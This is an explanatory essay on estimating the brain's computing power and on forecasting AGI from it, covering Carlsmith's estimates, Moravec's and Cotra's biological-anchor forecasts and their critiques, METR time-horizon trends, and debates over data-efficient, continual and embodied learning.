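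Moravec's choice to scale by volume also matters a great deal. By his own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply his retina estimate by only 1,000 and give 10¹². The retina also does more than he assumed. It can anticipate motion, adjust to different lighting and signal that something expected is missing. The neural networks that best predict its output suggest that the retina alone needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures, however, and suspects that the networks use much more computation than necessary.

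Carlsmith's own version of the method uses the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, which gives 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that classifying pictures takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, and that truly human performance would take 100 times as much computation as the classifier uses. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls the 1% and 100-fold assumptions "very made-up", so the agreement with his other estimates is weak evidence.

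### Energy and communication as limits

The third method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do no more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If each FLOP used eight-bit numbers and erased eight bits, the limit would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

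The brain's abilities might require more computing power than this limit, because the brain doesn't work by performing FLOPs and, in theory, a system can do very complicated computations while erasing few bits. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far below the limit, and he largely accepts their judgement.

The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's capacity to move information was no better than that of one V100, a processor that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and reached much higher figures. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate. The method also assumes that brains and computers strike a similar balance between moving information and processing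 it, which they may not.

### A network to imitate one neuron

The most striking evidence for a high figure comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the nearest millisecond. This required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed from the simulation one type of receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage around it, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

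Carlsmith calculated the computing power needed to run the seven-layer neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues described in a 2020 preprint, which imitates a single cortical neuron. The network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons this way would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure for the whole brain.

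There are good reasons to think this estimate is too high. The team measured how hard it was for one kind of network to imitate the neuron, and acknowledged that a much smaller network might do it. They also required millisecond accuracy, although the brain may tolerate small changes in timing. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system could ever do for us. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. The total is also about twice the eight-bit limit from Landauer's principle, another reason to suspect that the network is an inefficient description of the neuron.

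On the other hand, the network was imitating a simulation, and real neurons might be more complicated. As a direct test, the team proposed teaching a living neuron to do something that supposedly needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. If one did, the case for a high figure would be much stronger.

Another argument is that the branching shape of a neuron limits how much computation its dendrites can add. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated operation that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic branches each add up 100 of the inputs and apply their own 10-FLOP operation before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would be only about eleven times higher. But this argument counts every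 input at every time step. If the model otherwise does almost nothing between spikes, updating the branches every millisecond could still multiply its computation by 100 or more.

### Simple models or biological detail?

Carlsmith found that experts often started from different assumptions. Some began with simple models of neurons that had worked reasonably well and asked for evidence that anything more was necessary, while others began with the neuron's full complexity and asked for evidence that a simplification left out nothing important. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, thought people should plan around the most demanding estimates because so much was still unknown.

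A circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters shows why both views are reasonable. Fairly simple models reproduce its rhythms well. Astrid Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. This suggests that much of the biological detail doesn't matter. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its mechanisms also help it move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do. So a model can match the behaviour that researchers tested and still lack something the animal needs.

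We should also expect the known successes of simple models to come from the easiest cases. Researchers know most about circuits near the senses and muscles, where they can measure inputs and outputs. Several experts told Carlsmith that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling, their training, or wanting their own research to matter.

Neuroscientists have good reason to keep studying the brain in detail, but Carlsmith points out that forecasters have to bet on what that research will eventually find. If forecasters demanded proof that no further detail matters, they could almost never accept a low estimate of the brain's computing power, because nobody understands most of the brain's circuits well enough to provide that proof.

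AI systems now offer another kind of evidence. A language model needs roughly two FLOP per parameter to generate each token, which is a word or part of a word. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, so generating ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk, takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is below the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. This shows that a machine can do many language tasks with far less computation than it would take to model every neuron in a brain. It doesn't show that 10¹² FLOP/s would be enough for AGI, because the model can't do everything a person can.

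### The 20-watt argument

The brain's low energy use has also led some researchers to doubt that machines will overtake people. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan make this case in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023).

1. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. Computers use vastly more energy than that to simulate brain activity.
3. A superintelligence would have to surpass a large population of people working together, as well as a single brain.
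4. So it would need far more energy than even a highly industrialised country has available.
5. So it is very unlikely to emerge in the foreseeable future from today's kinds of computer.

They accept that new technology, perhaps modelled on biology, might remove the obstacle. They also think energy is a serious barrier to AGI as well as to superintelligence.

The first two premises are sound, but the conclusion also requires that a machine would have to simulate a brain, or use as much energy as a simulation would, to match its performance. Multiplication is again a counterexample. A person who takes 20 seconds to work out 17 × 24 uses about 400 joules of brain energy. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts, so one multiplication takes it less than a trillionth of a joule. It would be far less efficient if it multiplied by simulating a brain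 doing multiplication. Brains may be much more efficient than computers at other tasks, but we have to compare them task by task. The brain also shows that human-level performance on 20 watts is physically possible.

Even an inefficient machine might be worth running, because electricity is cheap compared with wages. The table shows the cost, excluding cooling, of running one machine with a person's abilities if H100s worked at full speed and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

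| Computation needed | Chips | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 700 watts | $0.07 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 70 kilowatts | $7 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1 million | 700 megawatts | $70,000 |

At Carlsmith's central figure, the machine uses 35 times as much power as a brain, but the electricity costs only a few cents an hour. The chip would cost more, about 70 cents an hour if it is bought for $30,000 and lasts five years. If the work instead required 10²¹ FLOP/s, replacing one worker would take the output of a large power station, and the energy argument would be very strong. The argument's strength therefore depends mostly on the same disputed estimate of how much computation the work requires.

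Moravec made a similar economic point in 1998. He thought the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to mimic a human mind, but he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to create one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available.

A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. According to Meta, training Llama 3.1 70B took about 7 million hours of chip time at up to 700 watts, or nearly 5 million kilowatt-hours, about 1,400 times as much. But Meta can copy the trained model as often as it likes, which spreads the training energy over many copies, while every person has to learn separately.

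Stiefel and Coggan's third premise has some force, because copies still need electricity to run. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each, machines doing the work of 100 million people would draw about 7 terawatts, roughly twice the world's average electricity output. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they would draw about 2% of world output.

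## Dates for AGI derived from the brain

To get a date for AGI from an estimate of how much processing the brain does, a forecaster also has to predict how quickly computing will get cheaper, how much somebody will spend on it, and whether the right software will exist by then. Moravec made several such forecasts between the 1970s and the 1990s, based on the computing power needed to run a humanlike mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based hers on the much larger amount of computation needed to train one. Her median date was 2052, which many forecasters now think is too late.

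### What Moravec predicted

Later accounts of Moravec's forecast disagree. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that Moravec projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. In a comment on that essay, Paul Christiano calls this a likely misreading and quotes the passage he thinks it comes from. Moravec wrote there that, if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would catch up by 2030.

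Moravec's own accounts show that his forecast changed a lot. The table combines *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) with the preface to his 1998 book, which he put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*.

| When he wrote | Operations per second | Machine | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1978 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for billions of dollars | In about 10 years, with a crash programme |
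| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 personal computer | In about 40 years |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | Hardware before 2030, humanlike competence in about 40 years |

His estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold over this period, but his date moved back mainly because he began to assume a machine at least a million times cheaper. He had realised that nobody would fund an Apollo programme for AI.

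In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that a $1,600 laptop in 1999 could carry out more than 500 million instructions a second. His target of 10¹⁴ instructions a second was 200,000 times higher, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At these rates, computers would reach the target in 2034, 2025 and 2017 respectively, and Moravec settled on the 2020s.

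This part of the forecast was very good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. (FLOPs and Moravec's instructions aren't quite the same thing, but they are close enough here.)

His dates for humanlike machines were later, from about 2038 in the book's preface to 2050 in the article, and could still turn out to be right. But some of the steps on the way are behind schedule. He expected versatile household robots with the spatial sense of a lizard by 2010, and then robots like mice, monkeys and people, each taking another decade.

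Moravec's adviser John McCarthy didn't accept that hardware set the pace of AI. He thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec foresaw that developers would train robots' programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. But his dates were for the onboard computers, and the computers used for training turned out to matter more.

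### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tries to predict when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to make the world economy grow ten times faster, at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. This definition is based on an AI's effects on the world rather than on whether it matches people at a list of tasks, so an AI could meet some definitions of AGI without being transformative.

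She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. She based this estimate on six biological anchors, which are quantities from nature used as guides to this amount, and weighted each by how likely it was to be the right guide.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷, later raised to 10²⁸ | 5% |
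| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size that learns from seconds or minutes of activity at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Long episodes, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same kind of network, with episodes of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with episodes of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the processing in animal brains since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

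She assigned the last 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The three horizon anchors have most of the weight. They start from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, which Cotra multiplied by ten because she expected human engineers to do worse than evolution. She then used this formula:

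training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does in one second of its own experience. H, the horizon, is the number of those seconds needed to tell whether one way of behaving is better than another. K × P^α is the number of these episodes the model must learn from, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra used about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, based on how existing networks behave.

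For the long horizon, F is 10¹⁶, H is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds (a year) and P is 3 × 10¹⁴. The model then needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes, roughly two per parameter, for a total of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Her median was 10³⁸ instead because she used a range of values for each input. Cutting the horizon from a year to nine hours reduces the training compute by a factor of about a thousand. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

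Cotra thought a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution probably gave humans this ability by favouring animals that learned well over their whole lives, so training a machine to have it might take similarly long episodes. An AI might then need a year of experience to learn one lesson. But Cotra also listed several ways to avoid this, such as having people reward behaviour they expect to have good results later.

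The evolution anchor is much cruder. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution. People hardly affect the total. She estimated that all the human brains alive today together perform slightly fewer FLOP/s than the worm-like nervous systems.

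### From FLOP to a year

In 2020, a dollar bought at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, the medium-horizon anchor would have cost $300 quadrillion, more than 3,000 times the annual output of the world economy. Three trends make it affordable over time, and the model's central assumptions about them were roughly as follows.

1. The price of computation halves every two and a half years.
2. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years.
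3. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to about 1% of the output of the largest economy.

By 2044, the first two trends would cut the cost about 600,000-fold, to around $500 billion, and spending would have risen to roughly the same level. So if the medium-horizon anchor were exactly right, somebody could afford to train transformative AI in the mid-2040s.

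Repeating this for every anchor and combining the answers by weight gives a probability for each year. Epoch AI lists the results as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a 10% chance by 2031 and a median of 2052. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", and two years later she moved her own median earlier, to about 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

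Yudkowsky thinks this whole approach is hopeless. On his view, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power developers have and how well they understand cognition. The better they understand it, the less computing power they need, but nobody knows the function that connects the two. Suppose AGI would take 10³⁵ FLOP with today's knowledge, and one unknown insight would reduce this to 10²⁷. Even someone who could predict the price of computers perfectly couldn't predict when AGI would arrive without knowing when somebody would have that insight.

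He illustrates the problem with the brain's 20 watts. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use power so differently. He thinks they use computation differently too, so we can infer little about one from a figure for the other.

The comments under his essay include some data on how hardware and knowledge interact. Christiano compared a modern chess program with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. The modern program could have won with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have made the winning computation well over a thousand times cheaper. Hardware therefore looks much more important than software for winning in 1995, but software looks far more important for reaching the level of 2015, because no practical amount of computation would get the old program there. So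 Yudkowsky is right that the function isn't simple, even for chess.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, defends a more modest use of Cotra's calculation, as a rough latest date for transformative AI. The calculation is about one expensive way to build such AI, which mostly involves making today's kind of network enormous. If that way would work, then by the time it is affordable somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky's point about unknown insights is no objection to this use of the calculation, because an unforeseen insight can only make the date earlier.

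But a latest date is useful only if the expensive method would work, and Yudkowsky doubted it. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3 would soon stop producing improvements, at around the level he expected of GPT-4. That suspicion now looks wrong, or at least unhelpful. Developers have since added new kinds of training, particularly for reasoning, but the leading systems are still very large neural networks trained by gradual adjustment, and they are far more capable than GPT-4.

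Karnofsky's reading also has a drawback. If AGI arrives in 2030, a latest date in the 2050s will have been correct but of little use to anyone planning around it. Cotra treated her probabilities as a rough central estimate, so it is fair to judge them as one.

### Cannell's argument for an earlier date

Jacob Cannell, who commented under the same essay, starts from similar biology but reaches a much earlier date. He argues that the brain is at best at the physical limits of practical computing, and that chips are now reaching the same limits. If so, computers have already matched the brain's hardware or soon will, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is about software. He also objects that Cotra spread her probability over many anchors with little basis in engineering.

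By Cotra's figures, a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation cost about $10 million in 2020, which a large company could easily afford. If training an AGI takes no more computation than this, a developer with a learning algorithm as good as the brain's could have trained one in 2020.

Yudkowsky rejects Cannell's premise that the brain is close to the physical limits. Even if Cannell is right about that, his argument, like Moravec's, gives a date only for the hardware. We can't infer from it how long it will take to find such a learning algorithm, and evolution's success is only evidence that one exists.

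### Why Cotra's forecast looks late

Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying on a check John Crox published in 2025. Crox had compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data. Davidson's update allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

The important quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times a year. (Confusingly, the measured growth in computation alone was also 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms contributed a further 3.0 times.)

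GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is close to 10³⁵ FLOP, a gap of about 12 factors of ten. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close this gap in 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years, which gives late 2041 when counted from 2020. Growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 11.7 years, which gives late 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and gave a lot of weight to the higher anchors. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

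Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30% a year, but the measured gain was about 200%. If we correct only this number, the 12 factors of ten take about 13 years. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were fairly close to what happened, even though she made them before the boom in data centres.

Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to classify images as well as a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a single well-defined benchmark. Her reduction explains about a third of her error on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from the study itself. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old image task,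 while the frontier had much more room for improvement.

Cotra wrote that she knew less about algorithmic progress than about any other part of the model. But she represented it with fixed rates instead of a range, so the final probabilities did not reflect her uncertainty about it. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made this criticism in 2022. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

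The figure of 10.7 is uncertain. Nobody has trained a transformative AI, so researchers can't directly measure how much less computation it now takes to train one. They instead measure the reduction on tasks that both old and new models can do, and the result depends heavily on which tasks they choose.

### Did the anchors matter?

Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that the forecast would barely have changed if Cotra had kept only the medium-horizon one. The table tests this by counting forward from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 at each growth rate.

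| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (10²⁸) | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon (10³¹) | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome (3 × 10³³) | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon (10³⁸) | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution (10⁴¹) | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, making the medium-horizon anchor a thousand times too low costs less than three years. That is remarkable for a quantity that people argued about so much. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP rather than Cotra's 10⁴¹, and even that would add only about four years.)

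But this works only while growth stays fast, and the size of the economy limits how long spending can keep multiplying. If spending and the amount of computation each dollar buys both stopped growing in 2030, and only algorithms kept improving, by a factor of 3.0 a year, the long-horizon date would move from 2035 to 2040 and the evolution date from 2037 to 2046. So the anchors matter little unless growth slows before transformative AI arrives.

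It is too early to say which anchor was right, if any. Alexander thinks we can already reject the short-horizon one, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience a model needs for each lesson during training, with the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. She allowed that a model might learn from short episodes and then handle much longer tasks. If that is part of how today's models manage tasks that take hours, it counts in favour of the short-horizon anchor.

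### Testing the lifetime anchor

We can test the lifetime anchor best because training runs have already passed it. The unadjusted biological figure is 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty times the biological figure. Estimates for some later models are above 10²⁶.

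How good a guide the lifetime anchor was depends on what counts as AGI. If conversing and passing exams about as well as an educated adult were enough, GPT-4 would come close, and the anchor would have been a rather good guide. On the broader checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored only 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, although its training almost certainly used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If AGI has to transform the economy, the anchor was clearly too low, since world growth is far below 30% a year.

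On most definitions, matching a brain's lifetime of computation isn't enough with the training methods we have. Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, had already allowed for this by multiplying the figure by a thousand, partly because existing models needed so much more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. She also reasoned that if about 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would already have paid for it, so she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

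Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute also seems to have passed her adjusted figure of 10²⁸ in about 2025. However, she treated 10²⁸ as the middle of a wide range with a long upper tail, so passing it doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

The test also assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which only the largest training runs have exceeded. At 10²¹ FLOP/s it comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any training run has used. Someone who thinks the brain's fine biological detail matters can therefore accept all the evidence about GPT-4 and still believe in the anchor.

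### Extrapolating what AI systems can do

In 2020 forecasters had little other evidence. The best language models could do almost nothing that would take a person more than a minute, so nobody could plot a useful trend in the length of tasks they could complete. Forecasters can now plot one using data from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives AI systems the same tasks. It then calculates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes half the time. This was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

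A forecaster can extend this trend without knowing anything about neurons. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would put month-long tasks in early 2027. The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, which would put them in early 2028. These dates are about a year apart, whereas Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³.

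This is a big improvement, since the forecast starts from what machines have done rather than from an analogy. But the forecaster still has to decide what length of task would amount to AGI. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI would start to seriously accelerate its own development at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. He adds that this might correspond to a quite different number on METR's graph. The guess serves the same purpose as Cotra's anchors, though a tenfold error in it would move the forecast date by less than two years at either doubling time.

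A bigger worry is that METR needs tasks with clear instructions and a result it can score, and much of what people do at work isn't like that. Completing half of these tasks is also well short of what most employers would accept. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long, so the data are worst for the part of the trend that most interests forecasters.

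A trend in performance also doesn't show what is driving it. The time horizons started growing faster in 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and forecasters could not have predicted that change from the earlier data. If growth in spending on computation slows, the time horizons may grow more slowly too. Cotra's model is more useful here because it includes spending and prices, so a forecaster can enter a slowdown and see how much later the date becomes.

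## Human ways of learning that machines are said to lack

Anyone who extends a trend in AI performance assumes that the remaining tasks don't require abilities that the systems lack. Many neuroscientists and some leading AI researchers doubt this, and they tend to point to the same few abilities. People learn from little data, keep learning all their lives, learn by moving around in the world, and have innate drives that steer what they learn. For each ability, a forecaster needs to know whether AI lacks it and whether the work expected of AGI requires it.

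### Learning from little data

Recordings of families by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) suggest that a child hears two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is between 130,000 and 470,000 times as many as the child hears by twelve.

Driving gives a similar ratio. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that its writer had to log 50 hours of supervised practice to get a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. If the learner averaged 30 miles an hour, the cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads alone. But this overstates how much driving Waymo's software needed, because the total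 includes ordinary taxi trips, and Waymo kept developing the software after it could have passed a driving test.

These ratios leave out what a child starts with. A language model begins with random weights, while a baby's brain was shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright argues that training a language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. If he is right, we should compare training with evolution and childhood combined, and the machine no longer looks slow by that comparison.

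However, evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. That is far less than a thousandth of a bit for each synapse in the brain, and Llama's weights take up almost 200 times as many bits as the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019 and argued that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain. People may inherit mainly a good way of learning, plus a few head starts such as newborns' preference for face-like patterns. If the inherited part is that short, somebody might discover it and write it as a program.

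Children also receive more than words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated in talks that two million nerve fibres each carry about one byte a second from the eyes to the brain. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which gives a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable with the training text of a large language model. But most of these bytes repeat what the eye saw a moment earlier, and children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without them.

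Since 2023 the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge have asked researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, to test how well models can learn from child-sized data. Wilcox and other organisers (2025) concluded from the first round that models can learn robust generalisations about language from this much data, though not yet by cognitively plausible mechanisms. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed later winners and related studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, and found that models trained on child-sized data generally still fall short of people on syntax.

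The tests typically use pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues cite the objection that such tests are too easy, because people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

The training is also less childlike than the word limits suggest. Models in the 2025 round could go through their data ten times, so a model with 100 million words could process a billion. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit computation. The 2024 winner added educational web pages and machine-written text to the standard data, so only about 10% of its words came from speech directed at children. One of the 2025 winners used no such speech.

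Making training more like childhood hasn't reliably helped. Bazin and colleagues report that realistic data have a mixed effect on scores, and that ordering the material from easy to hard doesn't consistently improve them. A participant writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* is more positive, saying that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. Most of this evidence is about English, but the 2026 round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

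Developers can still use trillions of words where they exist, and they pay for the training only once. A trained model can learn some new things quickly from its context, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Data efficiency matters more for performance where there are few examples, as with the first cases of a new disease. A model might still cope if those cases resemble something in its training data, but nobody can assume they will.

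### Learning after training

People's synapses keep changing with experience. According to one influential account, the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly, partly while the hippocampus replays them during sleep. In *Adaptive Intelligence*, Mathis (2024) writes that animals continually adjust their actions to feedback and that building AI that does this is a major challenge.

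Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in the context and can improve the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the weights. Unless the correction is also stored outside the model and supplied again, the model can make the same mistake in a later conversation.

Letting a network's weights change with use can destroy earlier learning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add one to other digits and then taught it to add two. It soon lost the ability to add one. Developers can reduce this "catastrophic forgetting" by mixing old examples with new ones, but they then have to keep the old data and continue training on it. A system whose weights keep changing would also be harder to check, because the version in use next month would not be the one that testers examined.

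Long contexts make up for part of the lack of continual learning. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Once the context is full, the system has to drop material, summarise it, or save it in files that it can search later. These files work well for facts, instructions and records of earlier work. Astra did much better at ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it preserved more of its earlier reasoning, although its weights stayed the same. Developers also release new models trained on newer data, which is a slow kind of continual learning, but every copy of the new model has what was learned.

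Notes seem less suited to passing on skills. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away after a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. No student would learn to play well this way. The example is a little unfair to language models, since they start with a lot of relevant skill. A better comparison might be leaving notes for an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, which could work quite well. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as people do.

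Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), has a more basic objection. He told Patel in 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what happens when it acts. In his view, they have no real goal and therefore no way to judge whether an action was right. That claim seems too strong now that developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. But this training normally stops before release, so his complaint that models don't learn on the job still stands.

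Some kinds of work are more likely than others to require continual learning. An AI system can write a program or check a contract using the information that fits in its context window. To replace someone who has spent ten years learning how a particular factory runs, it would need either a way to keep learning or much better records than most factories have.

### Learning through a body

Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around, pulling the other along in a basket, and both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. The passengers did not, but they caught up after two days of running about in the light, so learning these skills required movement, but not much of it.

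LeCun thinks today's language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change and how the AI's own actions will affect it. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta. His proposed design for a world model, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. For example, it could predict that a car will turn left without predicting each leaf on the trees behind it. His company, AMI Labs, aims to build world models that can predict the results of actions in general.

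Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, learned from over a million hours of video and only about 62 hours of robot recordings. Transformer reports that a robot using it could move specific objects on command without having seen them before. The model seems to have needed only a little experience of movement after a lot of watching, like the kittens in the basket. But moving objects around a table is a narrow skill, and Transformer says planning with world models is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

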